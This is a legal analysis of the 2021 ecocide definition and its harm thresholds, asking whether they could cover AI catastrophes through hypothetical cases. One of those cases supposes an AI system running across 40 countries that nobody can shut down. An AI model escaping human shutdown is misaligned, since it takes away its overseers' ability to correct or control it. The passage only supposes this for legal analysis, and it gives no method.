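# Can the harm thresholds of ecocide be adapted to AI catastrophe?

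## What does the 2021 definition of ecocide say?

Ecocide is a proposed international crime, the mass destruction of the natural environment. The American biologist Arthur Galston appears to have been the first to use the word, in 1970, when US forces were spraying herbicides over the forests of Vietnam. Lawyers later drafted several versions of the crime, but the International Criminal Court took up none of them. In June 2021 a group of twelve lawyers (the Panel) published a new definition, which is now before the Court's member states. It sets what may be called harm thresholds, which require the likely damage to be severe and either widespread or long-term.

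Advanced artificial intelligence raises fears of harm on a similar scale. An AI model might help someone kill very large numbers of people. People might lose the ability to correct, limit or shut down an AI system ("loss of control"), or AI failures might bring whole economies to a halt. No core international crime explicitly covers AI. The ecocide thresholds are an obvious place to look for a model, since lawyers wrote them for harm that is vast, may still lie in the future and often comes from ordinary business. How useful they would be depends on their exact wording.

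### The Court and its four crimes

The Rome Statute is the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague and defines the four crimes the Court can try, usually called the core crimes. Genocide is killing, or committing one of a few other listed acts, with the aim of destroying a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are listed acts such as murder, enslavement and persecution when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict. Aggression is the planning or launching of an illegal war by a state leader. The Court tries individuals, not companies or states, and in most cases it can act only if the suspect's state or the state where the crime took place accepts its authority.

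This scheme protects the environment through one war crime, which covers attacks that do excessive damage to nature and applies only in wars between states. Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), a working group of the Court's bar association, pointed out in *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* that the ICC's prosecutors had not charged anyone with an environmental crime in more than twenty years. The Panel believes most environmental damage happens in peacetime, which the war crime does not cover.

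### The main sentence

The Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaigning charity, convened the Panel in late 2020. Dior Fall Sow, a former prosecutor from Senegal, and Philippe Sands, a British barrister, chaired it, and its members included a former ICC judge. Over six months, the Panel held a public consultation and agreed on a text to be added to the Rome Statute as Article 8 ter, directly after the articles on war crimes and aggression.

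The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood that they will cause environmental damage meeting the harm thresholds. The crime is complete once the person has acted, whether or not the damage occurs, so lawyers would class it as an endangerment offence.

The Panel took "acts" to include omissions, and also acts or omissions that add up over time. So a mining company's director who lets a waste dam decay for ten years could be as guilty as one who orders the sluices opened. Vanuatu, which later proposed the definition to the ICC's members, kept this reading in its draft Elements of Crimes, a document that lists what a prosecutor has to prove. The draft is annexed to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024).

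### The five defined terms

Paragraph 2 of the article defines five words. Three of them, "severe", "widespread" and "long-term", come from treaties on warfare, and the Panel wrote its own definition of each.

Damage is severe if any element of the environment suffers "very serious adverse changes, disruption or harm", including grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources. Because the definition introduces these effects with the word "including", human deaths count as one of the things that damage to the environment may involve.

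Damage is widespread if it extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border between states, or is suffered by a whole ecosystem or species or by "a large number of human beings". The Panel did not specify a number.

Long-term damage is damage that is irreversible or that nature cannot repair by itself within a reasonable time. Here too the Panel gave no number. The reasonable period would depend on the circumstances of the case, and a prosecutor could bring charges before it ended.

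The Panel found "environment" harder to define, because international law has no agreed definition of it. It chose to list what the term covers because criminal law may need more precision than environmental law does. It recognized that leaving the term open would let courts keep up with the science, as the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepares drafts of international law, had done in its own work on armed conflict. The Panel's definition covers the earth, its biosphere (the parts that support living things), cryosphere (ice), lithosphere (rock and soil), hydrosphere (water) and atmosphere, and outer space. The list does not include cities, power grids, banks or computer networks.

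The remaining word, "wanton", describes the conduct rather than the damage. An act is wanton if it is done with "reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" compared with the social and economic benefits expected from it.

### Why one threshold was not enough

A prosecutor would first have to show that the conduct was substantially likely to cause damage that meets the harm thresholds. The Panel thought that this test alone might be "overly inclusive", so the act must also be unlawful or wanton. Many legal, useful and careful activities do severe and lasting damage to nature. The Panel gave housing developments and transport links as examples, and the commentary on Vanuatu's draft Elements also lists air travel, energy and food production. Without the second requirement, the crime would cover a large part of the modern economy.

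An invented example shows what each threshold does. Suppose a government builds a deep-water port, with every permit in order, so that a region short of food can import grain. The builders know that the dredging will kill a coral reef that will never grow back. The damage is severe, widespread (because a whole ecosystem suffers it) and long-term, so if the harm thresholds were the only test, the builders would be guilty of an international crime. But they don't meet the second threshold, because they have broken no law and the loss, though terrible, is hard to call clearly excessive next to the benefit. If they had forged one of the permits, the act would be unlawful, and the size of the benefit would no longer be a defence. If the permits were genuine but the port served only a single hotel that already had a pier, the prosecution would have to show that the act was "wanton", and it would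 have a fair argument.

An act is "unlawful" if it breaches either national or international law. The Panel considered limiting the term to international law but found that too narrow, because environmental treaties contain few outright prohibitions and leave most of the rules to national legislatures. The same act might therefore be unlawful in a country with strict laws but not in a neighbouring one, where the prosecutor would have to prove that it was "wanton" instead. A state's permission would not make an act lawful if international law forbids it.

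Under the draft Elements that Vanuatu submitted to the Assembly of States Parties, the accused would have to be aware of the facts that made the act illegal, but would not have to know that it was illegal. The commentary on the draft notes that this rule could be harsh on someone who relied in good faith on a review body that turned out to have had no jurisdiction, and it leaves states the option of allowing a defence for such mistakes.

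"Wanton" requires weighing costs against benefits, and the word "clearly" gives the accused some leeway. Judges would consider what was foreseeable when the person acted, not what emerged later. According to the commentary on the Elements, the test also covers people who never weighed the two because they were indifferent to their duties and kept themselves ignorant. Where national law is weak, a court using the test could apply the basic principles of environmental law directly if a government had plainly failed to.

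The Panel's commentary and the Elements commentary differ slightly. Both say that legal, beneficial and responsibly run activities should not count as ecocide, but the Elements commentary adds that the activity should do less harm than the available alternatives. Article 8 ter contains no such condition, so a judge could apply it only through the weighing that "wanton" requires, or through a national law that already imposes it.

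### Where the proposal stands

The Panel's definition is not law at the ICC, and the Rome Statute still has four core crimes. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide as a fifth on 9 September 2024, using the Panel's wording. Vanuatu presented the text that day to the Working Group on Amendments, where member states examine changes to the Statute, and submitted the draft Elements in November. Support has grown slowly. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its backing in October 2024, and Weiss and colleagues record that Nigeria, the Republic of Congo and Burundi did the same in 2025.

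Adoption needs a two-thirds majority of the member states. There were 125 at the start of 2025, according to the UN's *Facing Threats, Attacks, Coercive Measures, International Criminal Court Remains Key*, a record of a General Assembly debate, so adoption would take 84 votes. Even after adoption, a change to Article 5, where the Statute lists the crimes, takes effect only for states that accept it, one year after each does so. If a member state did not accept the change, the Court could not try ecocide committed by that state's nationals or on its territory.

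Accounts of progress since 2024 differ. The chief executive of Stop Ecocide International, the campaign behind the Panel, told The Brussels Times (*Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*) that the idea had moved "at rocket speed", though she also said that the Working Group had spent 2025 mostly on aggression. PINA's *Pacific islands submit court proposal for recognition of ecocide as a crime* (2024) reported that Sands was "100 percent certain" that the Court would one day recognise ecocide, but also that the talks were likely to last years and meet fierce opposition. Both speakers helped bring about the definition, which is a reason to treat their confidence with some caution. Weiss and colleagues also want ecocide in the Statute, but they judged in September 2025 that the Court was in no condition to take on a fifth crime, given its money troubles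 and the US sanctions on its staff.

Those sanctions also affected the 2026 session of the Assembly of States Parties, the body in which member states oversee the Court and amend its law. The Assembly's bureau moved the session from New York to The Hague because the sanctions and US visa restrictions would have kept some participants away, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). Jimenez Martinez (2026) notes in *Governing Under Siege* that the session also shrank from eleven days to eight. It opened on 30 November and runs to 7 December. The programme published by the Trust Fund for Victims (2026), which works on reparations for victims of crimes under the Court's jurisdiction, lists draft resolutions for 6 December and the resolutions themselves for the closing day. As of 5 December, the outcome was still open and no vote on ecocide had been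 reported. The most closely related item on the programme was a side event on 3 December about environmental harm and reparations, with Vanuatu among the hosts.

The ICC prosecutor's office has published a policy on pursuing environmental harm through the court's four existing crimes. *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) examines another plan, which would add "environmental destruction" to the list of crimes against humanity in a separate treaty that states are preparing. Prosecutors using that list would still have to prove an attack on civilians, which the Panel's definition does not require. At the national level, Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April 2026, and Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*.

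### Three test cases

No published work appears to apply the Panel's definition to AI, so any such reading has to start from the definition's wording and apply it to specific facts. The three cases below are hypothetical and differ in how many people die, how far the harm spreads and how long it lasts.

In the pathogen case, a developer tests a new AI model before release and finds that it helps people make pathogens, but releases it anyway. A group uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 300,000 people in 20 countries. The pathogen harms no other species.

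In the escaped-system case, an AI system is running on servers in 40 countries and nobody can shut it down, but after six months no one has died.

In the infrastructure failure, faulty AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, cut off power and shut down payment systems in three countries for three weeks. The failure kills 400 people and costs $60 billion. Everything is working again within three months.

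## How high do "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" set the bar?

The Panel took "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" from the law of war, where treaties had used them since the 1970s. Those treaties differ on how many of the three criteria the damage must meet, how large an area counts as "widespread" and how long counts as "long-term". The Panel changed both the number of criteria required and the definitions of area and duration.

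### From "or" to "and"

In the early 1970s governments began to discuss the danger that armies would use natural forces as weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical draft treaties in August 1975, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in December 1976. The treaty, known as ENMOD, forbids its members to attack one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes, such as by causing a hurricane or a tidal wave, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

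The treaty joins the three terms with "or", so meeting one is enough. The Lieber Institute's *ENMOD*, an article from the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, calls this quite a low threshold, because an effect of any severity meets it by lasting more than a few months. Some governments still thought it too restrictive. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a short history of the treaty by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, attempts to clarify or remove the three terms during the negotiations and at later review conferences never reached consensus.

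The First Additional Protocol of 1977, which extended the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, uses "and" where ENMOD uses "or". It forbids any method of warfare that is meant to cause, or can foreseeably cause, "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes this as an absolute ceiling, which no military need can justify crossing. That is probably part of the reason the threshold is so high. The Protocol also applies to every weapon and tactic, including those whose users never wanted to harm the environment, whereas ENMOD applies only to people who set out to manipulate nature, so its lower threshold affects very few people.

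The International Law Commission kept the requirement that damage meet all three thresholds when it drafted a rule for peacetime. Article 26 of its 1991 draft code of international crimes would have punished anyone who wilfully caused widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, whether or not there was a war. It is the closest official predecessor of the Panel's crime. By 1996 the Commission had dropped the article and kept only a wartime version. This was part of a longer process in which ecocide disappeared from the UN's work as a distinct crime, as recounted by Adigun, a legal scholar at the University of Ibadan.

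Two years later the Rome Statute used the same three words, again joined by "and", in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), the Court's only war crime that mentions the environment. Its threshold is higher than the Protocol's because the damage must also be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expected.

### Three formulas and an oil spill

The tests are easier to compare as formulas. Let S, W and L stand for severe, widespread and long-term damage, ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". Damage can be severe or not, widespread or not, and long-term or not, which gives eight combinations.

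| Text | Test | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| ENMOD (1976) | "any": S ∨ W ∨ L | 7 of 8 |
| First Additional Protocol (1977), draft Article 26 (1991), Article 8(2)(b)(iv) (1998) | "all": S ∧ W ∧ L | 1 of 8 |
| 2021 definition | midpoint: S ∧ (W ∨ L) | 3 of 8 |

Suppose a shipping company sends out a tanker with a cracked hull and the ship breaks up. The oil covers 4,000 square kilometres of sea and wipes out a fishery and most of the local seabirds, and the coast takes six years to recover. ENMOD and the Protocol would not apply to a commercial accident, so the only question here is whether the damage is great enough. The spill is severe, and it is widespread on any of the older measures. If "long-term" means decades, as many lawyers read the Protocol, six years is too short and the spill fails the "all" test. It still passes the "any" test, and it passes the midpoint test because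 it is severe and widespread.

If the oil is instead a thin film that evaporates within a week and kills almost nothing, the spill meets only the "any" test. If the oil stays inside one lagoon of 60 square kilometres and kills mangroves that will never grow back, the damage is severe and long-term but covers too small an area to count as widespread under the older texts. That spill meets the midpoint test but not the "all" test.

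In its commentary for the Stop Ecocide Foundation, the Panel defends its choice with the same kinds of case. It thought the "any" test too low because damage that is not severe should never count as ecocide, and the "all" test unnecessarily high because it would let off people who expected to cause severe damage that was lasting but local, or widespread but temporary.

Not everyone agrees that the midpoint is the right height. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, reports two opposite views of the "all" test. The legal scholar Tara Smith has argued that it is too high to be useful in war but may be right for ecocide, while a member of the Panel has argued that it suits military attacks but is too high for ecocide. The disagreement seems to be about what the crime is for. If ecocide belongs beside genocide, there is a case for reserving it for damage that is extreme in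 every respect. If it is meant to cover peacetime damage that no other international crime covers, a test that almost nothing passes would defeat that purpose.

Killean draws on the Protocol to suggest keeping some weighing of harm against benefit for most damage, and she considers an outright ban on the worst, such as the extinction of a species or the complete destruction of a unique ecosystem. Something like the "all" test could then return as an upper tier, where benefits would not be a defence.

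### How far and how long

None of the formulas can be applied until somebody defines "widespread" and "long-term". ENMOD's negotiators defined its terms in a set of "Understandings", which they put in the negotiating record and not in the treaty. Widespread meant an area of several hundred square kilometres. Long-lasting meant a period of months, or about a season. Severe meant "serious or significant" disruption or harm to people's lives, natural or economic resources or "other assets". The negotiators intended these definitions for ENMOD alone.

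The Protocol does not define "severe", "widespread" or "long-term". The Panel found that the Protocol's background materials put "widespread" at thousands of square kilometres and "long-term" at decades. Some delegates at the drafting conference spoke of 20 or 30 years as a minimum, but the conference never agreed on a figure.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice between "or" and "and". If the tanker's slick covered only 900 square kilometres and everything else stayed the same, the damage would be severe, widespread and long-lasting on ENMOD's figures, but only severe on the Protocol's. It would therefore meet the midpoint formula only on ENMOD's figures.

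The Panel rejected both sets. It thought even several hundred square kilometres risked being too high a requirement, because it would exclude terrible pollution that harmed thousands of people in a single city. An exact area also makes little sense for damage to parts of the climate system, which have no clear edges. The Panel thought a season was probably too short and decades might be too long, and that both were somewhat arbitrary.

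Under the Panel's open wording, damage can count as widespread in four ways (it extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border, affects a whole ecosystem or species, or affects many people) and as long-term in two (it is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time). The midpoint test therefore requires severe damage that meets at least one of these six conditions. The Panel took the border condition from the rule that states must prevent significant harm to their neighbours. It took the condition about people from the ICC, which reads "widespread" in crimes against humanity as affecting large numbers of victims, and adapted the idea to cover ecosystems and species.

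Some of the six are easy to meet. Damage that crosses a border counts as widespread, and the definition sets no minimum for how far or how much of it must cross. A chemical leak into the Rhine at Basel, where the river leaves Switzerland, would be widespread within hours, while the same leak into a river in the middle of Brazil might not be. If the 900-square-kilometre slick drifted into a neighbouring country's waters, it would be widespread regardless of its size.

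This leaves "severe" as the main test for keeping minor cases out. The Panel said that ENMOD's meaning of the word set a high enough bar for ecocide, and that it had replaced "other assets" with "cultural" resources to recognise what places mean, particularly to indigenous peoples. It also changed ENMOD's "serious or significant" harm to "very serious" changes or harm, and required effects on people and resources to be "grave", but its commentary does not explain these changes. A court that read those adjectives literally would apply a stricter test than ENMOD's, which could change the outcome of some cases.

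### What investigators made of the words

Very few official bodies have had to apply the three words to real damage. The most detailed attempt concerned NATO's eleven-week bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which hit chemical plants and oil installations, among other targets. The prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, set up a committee to advise whether there were grounds to investigate, and it reported in 2000.

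The committee read the Protocol's test as a "triple, cumulative standard". It called the conditions extremely stringent and imprecise, and thought it would be extremely difficult to build even an initial case on them. It took "long-term" to mean years rather than months, which would exclude ordinary battlefield damage like that in France during the First World War. A UN environment team had found serious pollution at some sites and four "hot spots" needing immediate action, but no environmental catastrophe across the Balkans as a whole. The committee concluded that the damage did not reach the threshold.

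This was advice to a prosecutor, not a judgment, and the committee admitted that its evidence was thin. It had worked only from documents, and a year after the bombing it was perhaps too early to measure long-term effects. Its reading of "long-term" is still useful because it sets the bar at years, not decades. On that reading, the tanker's six-year spill could be long-term, and it would then pass the "all" test as well. The committee also noted a continuing disagreement about whether the oil spills and fires of the 1990–91 Gulf War had crossed the Protocol's threshold, even though soot from the fires fell on more than half of Kuwait.

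Other bodies have either found the damage too small or decided on other grounds. The commission that decided claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia after their 1998–2000 war considered the destruction of trees, gum and resin plants, and farming terraces, and found the evidence fell well below the threshold.

The inquiry that the UN Human Rights Council sent to Lebanon in 2006 considered a stronger case. That July, the Israeli air force bombed the fuel tanks of a power station on the coast south of Beirut, and between 10,000 and 15,000 tons of oil ran into the sea. A slick 10 kilometres wide covered 170 kilometres of coastline. If it was that wide throughout, it covered about 1,700 square kilometres, which is well over ENMOD's figure and at best on the edge of the Protocol's. The inquiry quoted the Protocol and the Rome Statute but did not decide whether the spill was widespread, long-term and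 severe. It found that Israel had failed to take proper account of environmental and health standards when it weighed up the attacks.

The inquiry could easily have found the damage "widespread" under the Panel's wording, because the oil reached Syria within days. The damage was very probably severe too, so the spill would have met the harm thresholds. The dispute would then have been about whether the attack was unlawful or wanton.

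Millar (2025), in *Has the ICC just advanced accountability for wartime environmental damage?*, notes that neither the Rome Statute nor its Elements of Crimes defines the three words, and that no ICC judgments have clarified them. The ICC prosecutor's office issued an environmental policy in December 2025, but Millar concludes that charges under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) are still highly unlikely, because a policy cannot lower a threshold set by treaty.

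Her main example is the Kakhovka Dam in Ukraine, whose destruction in 2023 caused huge floods and drained a reservoir. Some effects, such as salt building up in the soil, will take years of monitoring to assess. The Panel's definition would ease that problem a little, because a prosecutor could rely on evidence that, when the person acted, the damage was likely to be irreversible, without waiting years to see whether it was.

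### Too vague for a criminal court?

The ICC has to follow the principle of legality, which means people must be able to find out in advance what the criminal law forbids. The Panel's open wording makes its thresholds easier to meet, but it also makes it harder for people to know when they are about to cross them.

Gillett, a former international prosecutor, makes this complaint most pointedly in *A Tale of Two Definitions*. He observes that the Rome Statute lists the acts that can amount to each existing crime, whereas the Panel's definition of ecocide lists none. He argues that because the definition can also cover ordinary building and farming, people who can't tell what is criminal may give up useful projects for fear of prosecution. He adds that the phrase "substantial likelihood" makes the definition vaguer still.

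His own draft lists six kinds of act, based on existing environmental law, and a seventh for acts of a similar character. It also requires the damage to have happened. Yet it keeps the Panel's midpoint, severe and either widespread or long-term, so even a strong critic of the definition thinks the three words are usable. He objects that the Panel relied on them too heavily, because without a list of acts, people must judge mostly by the amount of damage whether an act would be criminal.

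The Panel left the list out on purpose. In a presentation, Voigt (2023), a Panel member, included a "general and abstract definition" among the Panel's choices. Killean sees the advantage of this, since a list may miss kinds of harm that nobody foresaw, but she thinks a general definition leaves prosecutors and judges with a lot to interpret. She would combine it with examples and a residual category for new kinds of harm.

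The appeal to familiar concepts is only half convincing. The words are familiar, but lawyers still disagree after nearly fifty years about whether "long-term" means years or decades, and the Panel gave all three words new definitions. Crimes against humanity give the Panel a better argument. The Rome Statute sets no number for a "widespread" attack on civilians either, and the ICC has still convicted people of those crimes.

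The comparison isn't perfect, though. Somebody who orders a massacre knows it is wrong whether or not a court later calls the attack widespread. An engineer who plans a dam may not think she is doing anything wrong until the damage passes a certain size, so the vagueness of the threshold matters much more for her. The requirement that the act be unlawful or wanton gives her some protection, especially where national law is clear.

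Numerical thresholds would give more certainty, and some AI laws define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage. But a fixed number lets a polluter work out how much harm it can do without committing the crime, and the Panel's example of the poisoned city shows how a reasonable-looking figure can exclude a terrible case. On balance, the open wording seems defensible for a crime meant to cover unforeseen kinds of damage, provided that the first judges to apply it explain what they think "limited", "large" and "reasonable" mean.

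### The parts that depend on nature

Three of the six alternatives make sense only for damage to the natural world, or at least to a physical place. A geographic area is a stretch of land, sea or air that investigators can map. Ecosystems and species are by definition parts of nature. Natural recovery applies only to things that can heal by themselves, such as forests, and not to things like payment systems.

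The other three have no such link. A computer fault can cross state borders as easily as an oil slick. The number of people harmed can be counted whatever the cause. Damage of any kind can be irreversible, including the loss of a language or an archive. A drafter could most easily reuse these parts of the thresholds for harm caused by AI.

In the Panel's text, however, all six describe damage to the environment, and even "severe" refers to harm to "any element of the environment". The pathogen case, with 300,000 dead in 20 countries, easily meets the tests about borders and numbers of people, but only if those deaths count as environmental damage.

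## Would mass deaths caused by AI count as damage to the environment?

In the pathogen case, a developer knowingly releases a dangerous AI model, and a group uses it to kill 300,000 people in 20 countries. The harm is easily large enough to meet the thresholds. It is plainly severe and far more widespread than required. The deaths average 15,000 per country, so judging by the Panel's example of the poisoned city, the outbreak in a single country would probably be widespread enough. Death is also irreversible, so the harm would count as long-term if the prosecutor needed to show that.

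She still has to prove "damage to the environment", because the harm thresholds only set how bad that damage must be. The pathogen harms no other species and leaves the soil, rivers and forests unchanged. She can therefore show environmental damage only if the people who died were themselves part of the environment.

### The case for counting the deaths

Under an inclusive reading, the deaths themselves are environmental damage. The Panel's definition of the environment includes the "biosphere", a word scientists often use for living things as well as the places where they live. Humans are living things, and the definition makes no exception for them.

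Gillett (2025) gives the clearest published statement of this reading, though he dislikes it. *'Human, all too human'* takes the Panel's "biosphere" to include people and concludes that severe and widespread harm to them would in theory be ecocide, even if they lived in large cities. Gillett raises this as a danger because he wants the crime to protect nature. A critic has some reason to read a text as broadly as possible, and he spends only a few sentences on the point. Still, he is a former international prosecutor, and he found the reading natural enough to state without argument.

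The definition of "severe" also helps the prosecutor. Damage is severe if it involves very serious harm "to any element of the environment, including grave impacts on human life". The word "including" normally introduces members of the class named just before it, as in "fruit, including apples". On that reading, a grave impact on human life is a kind of harm to an element of the environment, and that element can only be people.

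The definition of "widespread" also suggests that mass deaths would count as damage to the environment. It covers damage "suffered by" a whole ecosystem, a whole species or "a large number of human beings". Poachers who shoot the last rhinos of a species damage the environment by killing them, even if they harm no other part of nature. The Panel applied the same words, "suffered by", to human beings, so it seems arbitrary to treat their deaths differently.

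The Panel also proposed a new paragraph for the Rome Statute's preamble, taking part of the wording from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges wrote in that opinion that the environment represents "the quality of life and the very health of human beings". If the environment includes human health, an epidemic damages the environment.

### The case against

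On the narrow reading, people can suffer the effects of environmental damage, but killing them does not in itself damage the environment. The most obvious support for this reading is a footnote in which the Panel described the biosphere as "that part of the planet that can support living things". This description makes the biosphere a place, which people live in much as they live in a house. The Panel also traced the "eco" in "ecocide" to the Greek *oikos*, meaning house or home, which fits this view. On this reading, the pathogen kills people without damaging the place they live in.

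The footnote alone can't settle the question, though. If the biosphere is only a place, it excludes rhinos as well as people, and the Panel presumably didn't mean to leave out the extinction of a species.

A better argument rests on the order of cause and effect. In the proposed preamble, the destruction of the environment endangers "natural and human systems", so the environment is harmed first and people are harmed as a result. The Stop Ecocide Foundation commentary on "widespread" follows the same order, since the Panel's example is environmental damage that harms thousands of people in a city. The order was also there when the idea of ecocide began. *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism* (Winter, 2023) recounts that Arthur Galston worried that herbicides would kill Vietnam's mangroves, that shellfish and migratory fish would lose their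 habitat, and that people who depended on them for protein would go hungry.

This order also answers the argument from "including". The same list contains "cultural or economic resources", and the Panel can't have meant that wiping out a country's savings is environmental damage, so being on the list doesn't make something part of the environment. The Panel added "cultural" because of what places mean to people. A sacred mountain can be a cultural resource, but it is part of the environment because it is a mountain. It is natural to read "human life" in the same way, so that deaths make damage severe when they result from harm to something like a river or the air.

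The Panel took the idea of "a large number of human beings" from the law on crimes against humanity, where it measures how far an attack extends. Counting the people harmed can likewise show how widespread environmental damage is, but it doesn't settle whether their deaths are themselves environmental damage.

The inclusive reading, which counts people as elements of the environment, would also make every sufficiently large killing environmental damage, whatever the weapon. The Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which many of the killers used machetes, would have met the harm thresholds of ecocide. Yet the Panel presented ecocide as a fifth crime, for a kind of harm that the other four did not cover. Stop Ecocide International, the campaign behind it, still understands the crime that way. Its *About* page describes ecocide as "mass damage and destruction of nature". A campaign's website is weak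 evidence of what a legal text means, but it is some evidence of how an ordinary person would understand the word.

The inclusive reading would also let some developers argue that the expected benefits of an AI model outweighed the deaths it caused, an argument that a defendant charged with murder cannot make. If the developer broke no law, the prosecutor would have to show that the release was "wanton", which means weighing the damage, including the deaths, against the expected benefits.

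The narrow reading is better, mainly because it makes sense of "economic resources" and of the preamble. It remains open to doubt because the rhino argument has no fully satisfactory answer. The Panel plainly counted some living things as part of the environment and never stated that humans were excluded.

### What Article 22 does to the doubt

Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly and must not extend it by analogy. If the definition is ambiguous, they must interpret it in favour of the person under investigation or on trial. The article is the Statute's version of the principle of legality.

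Suppose a statute makes it a crime to poison a well. If a man poisons a loaf of bread and kills as many people as a poisoned well would have, a judge who convicts him because the two acts are equally wicked has extended the crime by analogy. If he instead poisons a rain barrel, and "well" in the statute could reasonably be read to include or exclude rain barrels, the ambiguity rule requires the judge to acquit him.

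A prosecutor who argued that 300,000 deaths from a virus are as bad as 300,000 deaths from a toxic cloud would be reasoning by analogy. The inclusive reading of "environment" needs no analogy, because it treats people as literally part of the biosphere. On that reading, deaths from a pathogen seem closer to a case the definition already covers.

Before reading an unclear word in the accused's favour under Article 22, judges would try the ordinary methods of interpreting a treaty, looking at the words, their context and the purpose of the text. A broad term is also not always ambiguous. Crimes against humanity include a residual category of "other inhumane acts", and Gillett notes that the ICC's appeal judges found it precise enough in the case of Dominic Ongwen, a Ugandan rebel commander. A prosecutor could argue that "any element of the environment" is likewise broad but precise enough.

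Specialists disagree about whether the Panel's text treats people as part of nature. Gillett thinks it does, because of the word "biosphere". Others think it treats them as separate, because the "wanton" test weighs damage to the environment against benefits to people. It is hard to see how a court could call the meaning clear when two parts of the definition support different readings. The Panel also made the prosecutor's case harder by defining "environment" with a fixed list instead of leaving the term open.

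*Criminalizing Ecocide* (2025), by Hamilton, a law professor at American University, gives a practical reason to expect the same result. Hamilton considers the smaller step of whether prosecutors applying the "wanton" test would count the human suffering that follows from environmental damage. She thinks international criminal lawyers would not read such harm into the text unless the drafters spelled it out, even though environmental economists routinely count it and the proposed preamble mentions human systems. She also thinks they would resolve any doubt in favour of the accused. If she is right, they are even less likely to accept that human deaths can themselves be environmental damage.

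The prosecution therefore has to show that the inclusive reading is right, while the defence only has to show that the narrow reading is still reasonable after the judges have tried every other way to settle the meaning. The Panel's wording should allow the defence to do that, so the pathogen case would fail before the court considered what the developer knew.

### The same deaths by other routes

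Three variants of this case have the same developer, 300,000 deaths and 20 countries, and differ only in how the harm happens. In the first, the pathogen kills wild mammals as well as people. In the second, saboteurs use the AI model to break into the control systems of nuclear reactors, and people die from the radioactive material that escapes. In the third, criminals use the model to shut down hospital computers, and patients die because they can't get dialysis, ventilation or emergency surgery. The table shows whether each case would meet the harm thresholds. A prosecutor would still have to prove that releasing the model was unlawful or wanton, and that the developer knew of the danger.

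| Case | What suffers harm | Inclusive reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pathogen | People | Meets them | Fails |
| Pathogen that also kills wild mammals | People and animals | Meets them | Depends on the animals |
| Radioactive release | Air, soil and water, then people | Meets them | Meets them |
| Cyberattack on hospitals | Computers, then people | Meets them | Fails |

The narrow reading gives its strangest results when the pathogen also kills other mammals. If it kills 2,000 deer in a region where deer are common, and the herds recover within a few years, the harm to nature is hardly "very serious". On the narrow reading, the human deaths cannot make it so, because they do not result from the deaths of the deer. If the pathogen instead kills the last 800 members of a species of ape, the damage is severe, widespread (because an entire species suffers it) and irreversible.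 The developer could then face a charge of ecocide, but the 300,000 human deaths would not help prove that the harm thresholds were met.

In a third version, the pathogen settles in wild bats, which go on infecting people for decades. The deaths that come from the bats would count towards "severe" even on the narrow reading, because they result from a harmful change in a wild population. Whether deaths count therefore depends on facts about wildlife that the developer may never have thought to test.

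Ecocide could give more weight to 800 apes than to 300,000 people. This is less perverse than it may seem if ecocide is one crime among several. A law against burning down forests also ignores people who die elsewhere, but that doesn't mean it ranks trees above people. The worry is justified only if no other crime covers the human deaths.

The radioactive release clearly counts as environmental damage. Fallout contaminates the air, soil and water, which are all on the Panel's list, and this contamination kills people. The damage is both widespread and long-term. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants after a reactor accident, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so about an eighth remains after 90. Gillett reports that the legal scholar Tsilonis includes the 1986 Chernobyl disaster among his "infamous ecocides". According to The Brussels Times, the ICC prosecutor's December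 2025 policy also allows charges under existing crimes when pollution kills people.

The hospital attack is the hardest case for the inclusive reading. If people are part of the biosphere, how they die makes no difference, so deaths caused by a computer failure would count as an environmental crime, which few people would accept. Defenders of the inclusive reading could add a condition that the harm must travel through the natural world, as a virus does. The Panel's definition contains no such condition, and adding it would make the argument depend on something in the air or water having become dangerous to people, rather than on people being part of the environment.

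A prosecutor would have a more promising argument if she dropped the claim about people and said that the pathogen contaminated the environment. This would work well if the group had put something like cholera into rivers, because the water would be worse than before and people would die from drinking it, as in an ordinary pollution case. With something like influenza, which passes from one person to another, she would have to argue that a virus hanging briefly in the air of shops and bedrooms is "very serious" harm to the atmosphere, a standard that a gas leak in a kitchen would also meet. The outcome might therefore depend on how the disease spreads, even though the developer did the same thing in both cases.

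### Is the crime too centred on people?

The two readings reflect an older dispute about what ecocide should protect. Lawyers call a rule anthropocentric if it puts human interests first and ecocentric if it values nature for its own sake. The ICC's present law is firmly anthropocentric. When the prosecutor's office consulted on its environmental policy, Sarlieve and Martini (2025) responded that prosecuting environmental harm that affects no people would substantially expand the Statute. Many campaigners want a new crime in order to remove that limit. A contribution to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* argues that a separate crime would recognise the destruction of the environment as a harm in its own right.

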